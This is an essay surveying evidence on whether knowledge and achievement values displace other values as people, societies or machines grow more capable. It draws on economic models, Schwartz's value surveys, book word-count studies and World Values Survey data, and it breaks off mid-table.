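# Do knowledge and achievement crowd out other values as agents become more capable?

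## What it would mean for knowledge and achievement to crowd out other values

Values are what an agent treats as worth pursuing, such as comfort, friendship, honour, safety or truth. Both individuals and societies change their values over time. One hypothesis is that as people, societies or machines become better at getting what they want, they come to care more about knowledge, novelty, achievement and efficiency, and less about everything else. The philosopher John Danaher calls the study of how values might change in the future "axiological futurism".

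The hypothesis is hard to test because most of the facts that seem to support it can also be explained without any change in values. For example, a country may spend far more on universities than it did in 1900 because its people value learning more, or just because it is richer.

### The terms

An agent values some things for their own sake (final values) and others because they help it get something else (instrumental values). Knowledge can be both at once. A chemist may want to understand a reaction in order to make a drug, and would still want to understand it if no drug came of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* leaves open whether such goods matter to us for their own sakes or for what they help us achieve. In a lecture published by the University of Oxford (2024), the philosopher Thomas Hurka called knowledge and achievement goods that make a life better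 apart from any pleasure they cause or any desire for them. But his claim is about what is good, while the crowding-out hypothesis is about what agents care about, so he could be right even if nobody's interest in knowledge ever grew.

Epistemic values are knowledge, understanding, truth and discovery. Achievement values are success at difficult things and the competence and efficiency that lead to it.

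The value weight of a thing is how much of other things an agent gives up to get more of it. Someone who gives up £10,000 a year to stay in research puts more weight on research than a colleague in the same position who would give up at most £2,000. Weights are comparable only when the agents, or one agent at two dates, face the same choice from the same starting point, since a millionaire can give up £10,000 easily.

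Crowding out is a fall in the weight of other final values caused by a rise in epistemic or achievement values. If churchgoing matters less to people because the state has taken over poor relief, and curiosity happens to grow in the same decades, both trends fit the hypothesis. But this is not crowding out, because the growth in curiosity did not cause the decline in churchgoing.

Capability, an agent's power to reach its goals, can come from intelligence, wealth or technology. A person can gain one without the others, as a lottery winner gains wealth. Findings about one do not carry over to the others. For instance, the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, does not cover how money affects people.

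### Four changes that look alike

Suppose the people of a country put a larger share of their time and money into science each decade, and a smaller share into festivals, churches and family visits. This shift could be crowding out only if they now give less weight to festivals, churches and family, so that they would give up more of them for the same gain in knowledge even if nothing else in their lives had changed.

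But perhaps they care about all of it as much as before and have more resources. Family visits then take a smaller share of a larger total, much as rich households spend a smaller share of their budget on food than poor households do, without liking food any less.

Agents may also want science for what it brings. A government that funds physics to get better weapons has raised its spending on knowledge, but its final values could be the same as they were in the Middle Ages.

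Or they may be applying an old value to new things. People who always valued careful work in joinery may now value it in laboratories too. Behaviour can change a good deal in this way. In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally*, Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009) had people think about equality and then divide points between groups. Those who had thought about a typical case of equality divided the points more equally than those who had thought about an unusual case or had only been reminded of the value. An observer who used these divisions to measure how much each person valued equality would partly have been measuring which example came to mind.

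The philosopher Nicholas Rescher drew related distinctions in 1967, and Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, has taken them up again. Rescher's list has five entries:

- acquisition and abandonment, when a society takes up a value or drops it;
- redistribution, when a value spreads or shrinks among the members of a society;
- rescaling, when some values move up or down relative to others;
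- redeployment, when people extend a value to new things;
- restandardization, when people change the scale on which they judge how far they have attained a value, so that a house that passed for warm in 1850 no longer does.

Crowding out is rescaling, a change in the relative weight given to values, and abandonment is the extreme case. Extending an existing respect for careful work to the laboratory is redeployment. The list rightly omits bigger budgets and more useful science, since neither involves a change of values. Redistribution is the entry most likely to mislead, because a society's average weight on knowledge can rise without any individual valuing knowledge more. This can happen if the people who care about knowledge have more children, or if the firms they run outgrow the rest. This process is selection, in which some values spread because the agents that hold them survive, grow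 or multiply more than others do.

Nickel adds the category of "emergent" change, in which people take up values that belong to a new activity without giving up any others, often because they are young and the activity has no precedent. Much writing on value change instead assumes what Nickel calls the Simple Change Model, in which most individuals in a society drop one set of values and adopt another. One of Nickel's examples of emergent change is the efficiency and individualism that came with the Industrial Revolution. If that is right, a well-known rise of an achievement value crowded out no other values, at least at first, in the people who adopted it. Conflict comes later, when the new setting overlaps with old ones. For example, workers who put up with automated monitoring in the office object to it once they work from home. Change can also be "differential", meaning that groups in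 one society move in different directions, so a national average will describe none of them. Nickel illustrates these categories with short historical sketches and grants that they still need empirical testing, so they are possibilities to check for, not evidence of how often each occurs.

### A worked example

The gap between a changed value and a changed share is easiest to see in numbers. Take an agent that cares about two things, knowledge (*k*) and comfort (*c*), and whose satisfaction, or utility, is

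U = 0.25 ln(*k*) + 0.75 ln(*c* − 40)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. The 40 is the minimum comfort the agent must secure before anything else counts. Economists call this the Stone–Geary form. If each good costs 1 per unit, the agent does best by spending 40 on comfort first, then a quarter of the remainder on knowledge and three quarters on more comfort. With a budget *B*, the share it spends on knowledge is therefore 0.25 × (1 − 40/*B*).

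With a budget of 50, the agent has 10 left after the minimum and spends 2.5 on knowledge, or 5% of its budget. With a budget of 1,000, it has 960 left and spends 240 on knowledge, or 24%. The share never passes 25%. The same formula describes the agent throughout, and its comfort rises from 47.5 to 760, but someone who saw only the shares would conclude that knowledge had become almost five times as important and comfort less important.

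The same formula shows why the kind of capability matters:

| Case | Budget | Knowledge | Comfort | Share spent on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 5% |
| More wealth | 1,000 | 240 | 760 | 24% |
| Technology halves the price of comfort | 50 | 7.5 | 85 | 15% |
| Intelligence halves the cost of learning | 50 | 5 | 47.5 | 5% |
| Values change: both weights become 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% |
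| Values change and wealth grows | 1,000 | 480 | 520 | 48% |

Cheaper comfort triples the spending on knowledge, while quicker learning doubles the knowledge without changing the spending. The spending stays the same because the formula is logarithmic; with another formula, the share spent on knowledge could rise or fall. The agent whose values changed, on a budget of 50, spends a smaller share on knowledge than the rich agent whose values did not, so a larger share doesn't show that values changed. Rising comfort doesn't show that values stayed the same, either. In the bottom row, comfort has lost a third of its weight, yet the agent has eleven times as much of it as at the start. The change in values is visible in the comparison at equal budgets and prices, 480 against 240.

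Restandardization can also go unnoticed in the figures. If the agent with 1,000 comes to regard 400 units of comfort as the minimum, instead of 40, its spending on knowledge drops from 240 to 150 even though both weights stay the same.

Heavy spending on knowledge also doesn't show that an agent values it for its own sake. An agent might care only about comfort but live in a world where study makes the rest of its money go further, so that comfort equals (*B* − *k*) × *k*^(1/3), where *B* is its budget and *k* is what it spends on study. This agent gets the most comfort by spending a quarter of its budget on study. With a budget of 1,000, it spends 250, more than the 240 spent by the agent that loves knowledge. To tell the two agents apart, one would have to offer them knowledge with no possible use and see which one paid for it.

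### Schwartz's ten values

Psychologists can't observe a person's utility function directly, so they use surveys. Many of these surveys are based on a scheme by Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz distinguishes ten values by the goal each expresses and arranges them in a circle. The table lists the values in order around the circle, so the first and last are also neighbors.

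| Value | What the person wants | Side of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently, to create and explore | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success, shown by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
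| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | To keep the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people close by | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Understanding and welfare for everyone, and for nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values have similar motives and are easy to pursue together. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, a person busy with their own success tends to have less time for others who need help. Schwartz reports that samples from 67 nations support this structure.

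Knowledge is not a separate value in the circle. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the survey version of the scheme, lists curiosity and the wish to understand things under self-direction, and novelty belongs to stimulation. The hypothesis therefore becomes two predictions: security, conformity and tradition should fall as self-direction rises, and benevolence and universalism should fall as achievement rises. If self-direction and achievement both rose, one would expect pleasure, which lies between them, to rise as well, and that would not fit the phrase "less about everything else".

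There is some evidence that the trade-offs are real. In a laboratory game in Israel, 90 people could give up a little money so that a partner gained a lot. Schwartz found that 87% of those who rated benevolence high and power low cooperated, against 35% to 43% in every other group, so high benevolence went with more cooperation only when power was rated low. That result is a correlation, but *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* reports experiments by Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues. When they changed the importance people gave to one set of values, people rated compatible values higher and opposed ones lower. People reminded of achievement values did better at a puzzle and gave the experimenter less help, and reminders of benevolence had the reverse effect.

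This looks like crowding out on a small scale, but a reminder lasts minutes and changes what someone is thinking about, which may not be what they care about. Some famous experiments with such reminders, known as priming, have also failed to replicate. Still, priming does seem to affect behaviour somewhat. *Priming Behavior* (2023), a meta-analysis of 351 studies, found a moderate average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. It pooled primes of every sort, so it gives some support to priming as a method but little to the value circle.

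Researchers now apply the scheme to AI as well. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) located directions inside several language models that correspond to expressing each of the ten values, and found the correlations that Schwartz's theory predicts. They call the values a model expresses without special instructions "intrinsic", by which they mean that the model learned them in training, not that they are final values.

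### How the scoring can create a fall

From 2002 onwards, the European Social Survey used 21 short portraits of people to measure values. Respondents rated how much each person was like them on a six-point scale. Some people rate nearly everything high and others nearly everything low, so for most comparisons GESIS recommends centring, which means subtracting each respondent's average over all 21 items from their score for each value. Schwartz's reason for centring is that behaviour depends on how important a value is relative to competing values.

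Centring can lower a value's score even when the person cares about that value as much as before. If someone rates every portrait at 4, all ten centred scores are 0. Suppose that some years later they rate the two achievement portraits at 5 and everything else still at 4. Their average rating is now about 4.1, so achievement scores about +0.9 and each of the other nine values, including benevolence and tradition, scores about −0.1.

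Centring can also remove a real change. If someone comes to care more about every value by the same amount, their centred scores stay the same. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's average rating can itself be meaningful, as a sign of how much values guide their life. In data on 54,673 adults in 29 countries, people with higher average ratings more often reported a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22). Centring also changed the sign of some correlations. For example, the correlation between security and a sense of direction was 0.07 with raw ratings and −0.08 with centred ones. These correlations are small, as are many in the study of values.

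Raw scores also have a flaw, because some people tend to agree with every statement, which makes all values seem to rise and fall together. In GESIS's German sample, achievement and benevolence are supposedly opposed but correlate at +0.28 before centring, and it is unclear how much of that correlation comes from this tendency. Centred scores are the better measure of which values people would trade for others, but a claim that people have stopped caring about a value needs the raw score as well.

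### Two meanings of achievement

The word "achievement" poses a different problem, because the 21-portrait survey uses it for something close to a wish for status. One achievement item describes a person who wants to show their abilities and be admired for what they do, and the other describes a person who wants to be very successful and hopes that people will recognise it. A note to translators explains that the first person need not have great abilities; what matters is that others see them as able. In the German sample, GESIS estimated the correlation between achievement and power at 0.98, so the two were almost indistinguishable.

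A new 20-item version, in use since the 2025–26 survey round, keeps the same emphasis. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes its two achievement items, which are about being very successful and having one's achievements recognised. No item is about knowledge as such, and the nearest are about developing one's own opinions and having new experiences. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, so the data series that began in 2002 has a break.

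Philosophers define achievement differently. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines it as a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in some product. The product need not be valuable. Climbing Everest is an achievement even though standing on the summit is worth nothing in itself, and someone who gets there by helicopter has achieved nothing. An achievement can involve luck, as the discovery of penicillin did, if there is enough competence for the credit to be genuine. On this account, achievement is good because difficulty exercises the will and competence exercises reason. It doesn't require fame, and Bradford counts the subsistence farmer and the stay-at-home parent as living lives of achievement.

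A society could lose all interest in status and score low on Schwartz's achievement, yet still achieve a great deal in Bradford's sense. And if raising a family is an achievement, people who come to love achievement more need not value family less.

Bradford holds that difficulty is relative to the agent. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but for hardly anyone else. Learning to drive is an achievement, but driving to work afterwards is not. So as an agent becomes more capable, tasks that were once achievements for it stop being achievements. Karlan argues in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence* that the victories of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, may not be achievements at all because playing Go is so easy for it. A capable agent that cared about achievement in this sense would have to keep looking for harder things to do.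 It would also have a reason to avoid the helicopter, so the love of difficulty and the love of efficiency, both achievement values as defined above, can conflict.

Hurka's account has no such consequence, because an achievement's worth does not depend on how hard the agent finds it. According to Moore's *Event Summary* (2024), Hurka defines an achievement as an intention that someone carries out successfully because they are competent. Its worth grows with the generality of the goal, meaning how many people, objects, times and places the goal covers and how many lesser goals serve as means to it. Greater capability therefore brings more achievement within reach. But a general goal need not be a good one. All else equal, an evil plan on a grand scale might be as much an achievement as a hospital system, and Hurka appeals to motives and effects to explain why the hospital system is better.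 If achievement crowded out all of an agent's other values, the agent would have no reason to prefer the hospital system.

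## Evidence from printed books since 1500

Nobody surveyed people's values in 1700 or 1850, so researchers study how values changed over centuries by looking at printed texts. They usually start with a large collection of digitised text, called a corpus, and a list of words that stand for a value, such as "duty" and "obedience" for conformity. For each year, they count how often those words occur and divide by the total number of words, because a corpus usually holds far more text from 1990 than from 1890. If this share rises, they infer that the value has become more important.

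Most of these studies use Google Books, which has a public tool for counting words in millions of volumes. In *Increases in Individualistic Words and Phrases in American Books, 1960–2008*, Twenge, Campbell and Gentile (2012) give three reasons why word counts might follow values. Books record their authors' attitudes, publishers print what readers want to buy, and novelists copy the way people around them talk. If only the first reason holds, the counts reflect the values of a small, educated group.

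### Science, religion and progress before 1900

The longest series comes from England. In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2024) studied 173,031 works printed there between 1500 and 1900. They used a statistical method to sort the vocabulary into 60 topics, each a group of words that tend to appear in the same volume. One topic includes "acid", "heat", "carbon" and "sulphur". They then identified three clusters of topics, labelled them science, religion and political economy, and scored each volume on all three. The scores reflect a book's language rather than its subject. Newton's *Principia* had the highest religion score of the 16 famous works they compared.

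Around 1700, the wording of books that leaned towards the language of science was about 40% religious and 40% scientific. By 1850, the religious share had fallen to about 10% and the scientific share had grown to more than 60%. The journal version, by Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026), covers 264,443 works and dates the start of the separation between scientific and religious language to the middle of the 18th century, whereas the 2024 version dated it to the late 17th. Both versions show the same trend, but its starting date is evidently uncertain.

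This shows only that people who wrote about chemistry stopped mentioning God when they did so, not that knowledge pushed out faith. They may have kept writing about God in other books, and specialisation alone would produce the same curve. The corpus is also a poor guide to the total amount of religious writing, because it has relatively fewer religious works than a fuller catalogue of early English printing, which includes more sermons and other ephemera.

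Almelhem and colleagues also measured belief in progress by counting seven words: "progress", "advance", "improvement", "rise", "stride", "amelioration" and "betterment". They left out words with a technical meaning in science, such as "momentum", and words not yet in English in 1643, the year they give for Newton's birth. During the 18th century, the seven words became more common in works that mixed the language of science with that of political economy, especially those that also used many industrial terms. Works in purely scientific language stayed neutral about progress or scored below average.

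So the enthusiasm centred on useful knowledge. An author who recommends a better pump because it will enrich the nation values science as a means, and these counts are no evidence that the English came to love knowledge more for its own sake. The timing doesn't fit the hypothesis well either. In works that mixed science and political economy, the use of progress words grew mostly in the 18th century, then held steady through the 19th, when steam power and railways did far more to increase what Britain could do. If capability were driving the change, we would expect the steepest growth in the 19th century.

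### The language of fact rises and then falls

*The rise and fall of rationality in language* (Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues, 2021) is the most important study of the period since 1850. It tracks the 5,000 most common words in English and in Spanish up to 2019. To avoid picking words that suited a theory, the researchers began with principal component analysis, which finds patterns of change that many words share. The largest pattern was just the replacement of old words, such as "carriage" and "ox", by new ones, such as "cola" and "tech". In the second, words about science, procedures and institutions became more common as words about feelings, the senses and personal relationships became less common, and vice versa.

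They then tested this with two chosen lists of English words. One had 25 words for rationality, such as "science", "data", "method", "analysis" and "percent". The other had words for intuition and belief, such as "faith", "soul", "hope" and "feel". From 1850, the rationality words grew steadily more common relative to the intuition words. The trend reversed in the 1980s, and the reversal sped up around 2007. A smaller set of words gave roughly similar results in French, German, Italian and Russian.

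The reversal is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the mix of books in Google's corpus changed. Scheffer and colleagues estimate that fiction made up about 5% of the English books in the corpus until 1975 and about 35% in recent years, and novels contain more feeling and less data than nonfiction. The jump probably reflects what Google collected, since Twenge and colleagues report that fiction was 12% of the titles published in the United States in 1960 and 13% in 2002. When Scheffer's team removed the books that Google classes as fiction, the reversal remained, though the surge in words for feeling and intuition was smaller. They also found the reversal in the *New York Times*. From 2004 to 2019, words that became more common in books also tended to become more common in Google searches, which suggests that the counts partly follow public interest.

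The fall after 1980 is a serious problem for the claim of a steady trend. Technical capability grew by almost any measure between 1980 and 2019, as computers moved from offices to pockets. So the language of fact and the power of technology rose together for 130 years, then moved in opposite directions for the next 40. If word counts measure values, the value placed on knowledge doesn't always rise with capability. Rejecting word counts means giving up the evidence for the rise before 1980 as well as the fall after it. Accepting only the rise would require a reason why the counts went wrong around 1980. The influx of novels is one such reason, but it can't explain the fall in the *New York Times*.

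Weaker versions of the hypothesis could still be true. Greater capability may raise the value of knowledge only up to a point, or some other force may have outweighed its effect for 40 years. Scheffer and colleagues suggest a few such forces, including anger at economic policy and the spread of social media. But a hypothesis that allows for unnamed thresholds and outside forces is compatible with any trend, so the rise before 1980 is no longer much evidence for it.

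It is also unclear whether the word lists measure how much people value knowledge. The list for intuition and belief includes "truth", "wisdom" and "doubt", which most people would connect with the pursuit of knowledge. "Learn" and "knowing" are among the words most typical of the recent surge in personal language, and "understood" became rarer until 1980 and more common afterwards. The words that rose before 1980 and then fell include "budget", "personnel", "staff" and "procedure", so a good part of the rise and fall was in administrative writing. People's love of knowledge might have stayed the same throughout, in which case neither half of the curve would be much evidence for or against the hypothesis.

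The seesaw may be partly a result of arithmetic rather than crowding out. The 5,000 most common words make up most of any text, so if one large group of them takes up a larger share, another has to take up a smaller one. Centred survey scores have the same problem. Studies of short word lists largely avoid it, because twenty words that make up 0.1% of a text can become more common with little effect on the share of other words.

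### Duty, virtue and the self

For the hypothesis to hold, other values must also become less important. Greenfield (2013) predicted in *The Changing Psychology of Culture From 1800 Through 2000* that as Americans moved from the country to the city, words for duty, giving, belonging, religion and obedience to authority would become rarer in their books, while words for choice, possessions and the unique self would become more common. Both predictions held in American and British books. *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) reports that Zeng and Greenfield later found a similar shift in Chinese books between 1970 and 2008.

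We would expect this if tradition and conformity were declining, but the values that gained were mainly choice and possessions, which people can want without caring about knowledge. In Schwartz's scheme, choice belongs to self-direction, which also includes curiosity, while possessions belong to power.

Even the shift towards the self was uneven. Twenge and colleagues asked American adults online to suggest and rate words for individualism and for community, then counted the top 20 of each in American books. Individualistic words rose from 0.096% of all words in 1960 to 0.115% in 2008, but communal words also rose, from 0.121% to 0.133%. The communal increase came from a few frequent words such as "family" and "share", and disappeared when every word had equal weight. Among the individualistic words, "unique" and "personalized" rose while "independence" and "solitary" fell. Independence of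 thought is central to Schwartz's self-direction, so the study gives little reason to think that this value became stronger.

Words for virtue declined most clearly. Wheeler and colleagues describe two studies of American books by Kesebir and Kesebir (2012). In the first, general terms such as "morality", "conscience" and "character" became rarer over the 20th century. In the second, so did words for 74% of 50 specific virtues, from a list that included honesty and kindness. However, Kesebir and Kesebir looked only for overall increases and decreases, so they could have missed a change of direction within the century.

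Wheeler's team looked for turning points in the use of moral words in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. They tracked 304 words and word stems from a dictionary based on moral foundations theory, which divides morality into five areas of concern. They scored each word's frequency as a percentage of its own peak, so that common words would not outweigh rare ones.

| Set of words | What it covers | Course from 1900 to 2007 |
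|---|---|---|
| General morality | Good and bad as such | Steep fall until about 1980, then an equally steep rise |
| Purity | Sanctity, innocence, self-control | Steep fall until about 1980, then a rise |
| Harm | Suffering and care | Gentle fall until about 1960, steep rise from about 1980 |
| Ingroup | Loyalty and betrayal | Fairly steady rise |
| Authority | Obedience, order, tradition | Fall until about 1950, peak in the late 1960s, then a fall |
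| Fairness | Justice, equality, rights | Nearly flat, with a decline from the late 1970s |

The fairness row is unreliable because the words in that set did not rise and fall together. The other rows are enough to rule out a general decline in moral language. Words for loyalty became more common for a century, and words for suffering and care rose quickly after 1980, as personal computers and then the internet spread.

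The hypothesis also has some support, because general moral language fell while the language of fact rose, and it recovered when the language of fact declined. Crowding out would produce that pattern, but so would a change in the mix of books, because both studies used Google Books and Wheeler and colleagues did not separate fiction from the rest. Novels probably use "good", "bad" and "evil" more often than textbooks do, and their share began to grow at about the time the moral words began to recover.

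### Achievement in stories for children

In his 1961 book *The Achieving Society*, the psychologist David McClelland counted themes instead of words to measure what he called the need for achievement. In a later introduction, he defined this need as the desire to do something "better, faster, more efficiently, with less effort", and wrote that calling it a need for efficiency might have prevented much confusion. It is therefore close to the achievement values in the hypothesis, but fairly different from Schwartz's achievement, which is largely about recognition. McClelland attributed the wish for admiration to a separate need for power.

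To compare countries, he collected 21 stories per country from second- to fourth-grade reading books. The stories came from 23 countries for the 1920s and 40 for around 1950. Translators put them into English, and his team gave every character a standard English name so that the scorers would not know where a story came from. The scorers gave a story two points if it was about doing something well, and more for details such as a wish to succeed, a fear of failure or an obstacle to overcome.

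Countries whose stories scored high in the 1920s later increased their electricity production more than expected from their starting level. The correlation across 22 countries was 0.53. The correlation with growth in income per person was only 0.25, which could easily be chance. Scores for 1950 had almost no relation to growth over the preceding decades (correlations of 0.03 for electricity and 0.10 for income).

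McClelland tried to show that achievement values cause economic growth, but his figures for 1950 are the most relevant to the crowding-out hypothesis. The countries that grew fastest did not have the most emphasis on achievement in their schoolbooks by 1950, as they should have if becoming richer and better equipped made a society care more about achievement. Most underdeveloped countries also scored higher than developed ones at that time. Among peoples without writing, whose folk tales he scored in the same way, the level of technology had no significant connection with the need for achievement.

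McClelland reports a study by de Charms and Moeller of American reading books from 1800 to 1950. They scored every third page of four typical books for each 20-year period. Achievement themes became more common until about 1890 and then declined in every later period. The number of patents per million people followed nearly the same curve. However, each curve has only eight points, and any two curves that rise once and fall once at about the same time will match well.

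The decline after 1890 is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. By 1950 Americans had electricity, cars and far higher incomes, yet their children read fewer stories about striving. Over the same period, factual language was still becoming more common in English-language books, so knowledge and achievement, which the hypothesis treats as a pair, were moving in opposite directions. Achievement themes may also have declined in England while knowledge grew. Bradburn and Berlew, whose results McClelland also reports, scored English plays, ballads and accounts of sea voyages for these themes. They found a high level in the 16th century, a fall concentrated between 1650 and 1700, when Newton published the *Principia*, and another rise before the Industrial Revolution.

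Later tests of the link between achievement themes and achievement have had mixed results. McClelland's 1976 introduction includes two. In one, David Winter extended the growth figures for the 1950 sample to 1967 and found a correlation of 0.39. In the other, Kenneth Southwood found that the scores still predicted growth after he controlled for population, political competition and other factors. McClelland conceded that the lack of such controls was one of the book's biggest weaknesses.

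Bardi, Calogero and Mullen (2008), in *A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations*, used American newspapers from 1900 to 2000 to test the connection with patents. They chose three nouns for each of Schwartz's ten values and counted the pages on which all three appeared. For achievement the nouns were "achievement", "ambition" and "success". The share of pages with all three correlated with patents per person at 0.35, more strongly than for any other value. But it correlated at 0.76 with the number of films released per person, which was meant to indicate a different value, stimulation. The achievement words also appeared with the words for other values almost as often as with each other, so they don't distinguish achievement well from other values.

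The method worked better for the ten values as a group. On average, a value's words correlated at 0.56 with the behaviour Bardi and colleagues had matched to that value and at 0.07 with the other behaviours. None of the 30 words is about knowledge, though. The words for self-direction are "independence", "freedom" and "liberty", so the study can't show whether curiosity grew.

*The Stories Children's Books Tell Us* (Engeser, Hollricher and Baumann, 2013) applied the idea to bestselling children's books in seven German regions. Regions whose 1996 bestsellers had more achievement themes did better in international school tests, most clearly in 2006, when many of the books' first readers would have been about 15. Two similar predictions, linking themes of power and friendship to youth crime, failed. Seven regions is a very small sample, and the researchers formed some of them by grouping states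 with similar test results, which could have sharpened the contrast. The finding is also odd support for McClelland, because he wrote in 1976 that people with a high need for achievement would almost certainly not do better at school, since schools reward doing what the authorities think best.

### From word counts to values

Suppose scientific books use the word "data" ten times in every 10,000 words and all other books use it once. If scientific books grow from 10% to 30% of a corpus, the average rises from 1.9 to 3.7 uses per 10,000 words, even though no author in either group writes differently. Google took many of its books from university libraries, which have very likely bought a growing proportion of scientific works as science has grown. This may account for some of the rise in fact words before 1980.

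Removing fiction does not correct for a growing share of scientific books in the sample, because those books stay in. The check against the *New York Times* is more useful, since a newspaper's text is not affected by how many scientific books are in the sample. But even real growth in scientific publishing could come from greater wealth rather than a change in values.

Words also change their meaning. *How Does Scientific Progress Affect Cultural Changes?* (Giorcelli, Lacetera and Marinoni, 2019) found that "evolution", "survival" and "competition" became more common in public discussion soon after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and that several words tied to the theory changed in meaning and emotional tone. A researcher who used "competition" as a sign of achievement values would have recorded a rise in those values in the 1860s that was partly due to discussion of biology.

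The choice of words to count can also create an apparent trend. People asked to name words for a value think of words in use today, which will tend to have become more common. Twenge and colleagues warn that the true rise in individualism is therefore probably much smaller than the rise in their raw figures. To deal with this problem, Almelhem and colleagues repeated their count of progress words with a list drawn from a 1708 dictionary and got similar results.

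The hardest problem is that people can mention a value without holding it. They write about honesty when a politician has lied, and about safety when they feel unsafe. In the newspapers that Bardi and colleagues searched, the use of words for security rose sharply when the Second World War began and dropped when it ended. Americans' final values are unlikely to have changed twice in six years. Words for opposed values also tended to appear on the same pages, probably because the newspapers were reporting arguments between people who held those values.

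McClelland compared how often achievement themes appeared in several countries' reading books and in stories written by students from those countries. Across seven groups of college and private-school students, the correlation between the two scores was −0.10. Japanese reading books, for instance, had fewer achievement themes than Indian or Lebanese ones, but Japanese students' own stories had more. The students were not typical of their countries, but McClelland still concluded that the books might express national aspirations, meaning what people publicly say they care about, rather than the motives of any particular group.

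Word counts don't show how people trade one value off against another, so they can't measure how much weight each value gets. They also can't separate what people value for its own sake from what they value as a means to something else, since "science" counts the same in a defence budget as in an astronomer's memoirs. In surveys, people can say how much each value matters to them, but this evidence covers only the past few decades.

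## Evidence from value surveys in richer and poorer countries

Since 1981, World Values Survey researchers have asked representative samples of people in more than 100 countries many of the same questions. The results can be used to compare rich countries with poor ones, and a country's answers now with its answers decades ago. Capability in these comparisons mostly means wealth, sometimes combined with education or the kind of work people do, so the results provide little evidence about how higher intelligence would affect values.

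### What changes with wealth

Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the survey, and Christian Welzel found that two dimensions account for over half of the differences between countries on a wide range of questions. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values, with people at the traditional end caring more about religion, national pride and obedience. The second runs from survival values (order, economic security and conformity) to self-expression values (participation, tolerance, trust and quality of life).

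Inglehart and Welzel (2010) report in *Changing Mass Priorities* that in the surveys of 2005 to 2007, all high-income countries scored high on both secular-rational and self-expression values, while low-income and lower-middle-income countries scored low on both. Secular-rational values tend to spread as a country industrialises, and self-expression values tend to spread later, as services and knowledge work replace factory jobs. Both shifts can reverse, as they did in most of the former Soviet Union when its economies collapsed in the 1990s. Inglehart's explanation is that people who take survival for granted turn to other goals.

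Wealth predicts the second dimension much better than the first. In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) compared how well economic figures, such as income per person, and cultural heritage, such as a Protestant or Confucian past, explain the variation between countries.

| Dimension | Economy alone | Heritage alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | 33% | 56% | 76% |
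| Survival to self-expression | 76% | 53% | 79% |

The first two columns overlap because countries with a similar heritage often have similar incomes. For self-expression, economic figures add only 26 percentage points to what heritage already explains, so the economy's contribution could be anywhere from 26% to 76%.

Education matters less than nationality. Americans with university degrees have values closer to those of other Americans than to those of educated Europeans.

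### Ten measures, none about knowledge

Inglehart and Welzel use ten measures to place each country on the two dimensions. Five concern God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities children should learn at home. The other five concern happiness, signing petitions, homosexuality, trust in other people and a choice of national priorities. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* gives the wording of the measures.

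None of these survey items is about science, learning or truth. A country could therefore move from one corner of the map to the opposite corner without its people becoming any more curious. The word "rational" is misleading, since people can reach the secular-rational end of the scale without caring about evidence.

Achievement is nearly absent from the evidence too, and the few relevant findings conflict. People who want children to learn "determination, perseverance" score as more secular-rational, which is associated with wealth. But people in survival-minded societies, which are mostly poor, put hard work ahead of imagination and tolerance when they name qualities for children. In the University of Michigan's *U-M World Values Study explores why religion endures*, Inglehart says that people in rich nations place the greatest importance on leisure, relaxation and fulfilment outside work.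 This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people value achievement more as they get richer. But people in poor countries need to work hard to live, so richer societies may emphasize hard work less only because it has become less useful.

Several of the measures depend heavily on circumstances. For example, respondents can choose fighting rising prices as a national priority, and whatever their values, that choice makes far more sense when inflation is 50% than when it is 2%. Korotayev, Zinkina and Meshcherina (2019), in *Human Values and Modernization*, doubt that happiness belongs in a list of values. They add that widespread unhappiness in post-communist countries in the 1990s may have affected the correlations that Inglehart and Welzel found. In the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), Schwartz makes the more general criticism that surveys usually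 measure attitudes in particular areas of life instead of broad values.

### Whether achievement displaces concern for others

Schwartz's ten values allow a more direct test. If knowledge and achievement crowd out other values, openness to change (including curiosity) and self-enhancement (achievement and power) should become more important as countries develop, while conservation and self-transcendence (concern for others) should become less important.

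Schwartz and Sagie (2000), in *Value consensus and importance: a cross-national study*, surveyed 7,856 teachers in 42 nations. Teachers in more developed countries rated openness higher and conservation lower, as crowding out would predict. But they also rated self-transcendence higher and self-enhancement lower, which is the opposite of what crowding out would predict.

Surveying teachers in every country makes the samples easier to compare because everyone has the same job. However, teachers have chosen a job that involves learning and helping, and its pay and standing vary between countries. Self-enhancement also combines achievement with power, so a steep fall in power could hide a small change in achievement. Schwartz's achievement value is largely about recognition rather than the love of difficult work.

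Korotayev and colleagues used general population samples from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and found that the link between development and self-enhancement depends on the region. In Europe, self-enhancement was lower in richer countries and in those with more service workers. In Asia and North Africa, it was higher in countries with more service workers. Openness rose with development in both regions.

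| Group of values | Crowding out predicts | Teachers in 42 nations | Europe | Asia and North Africa |
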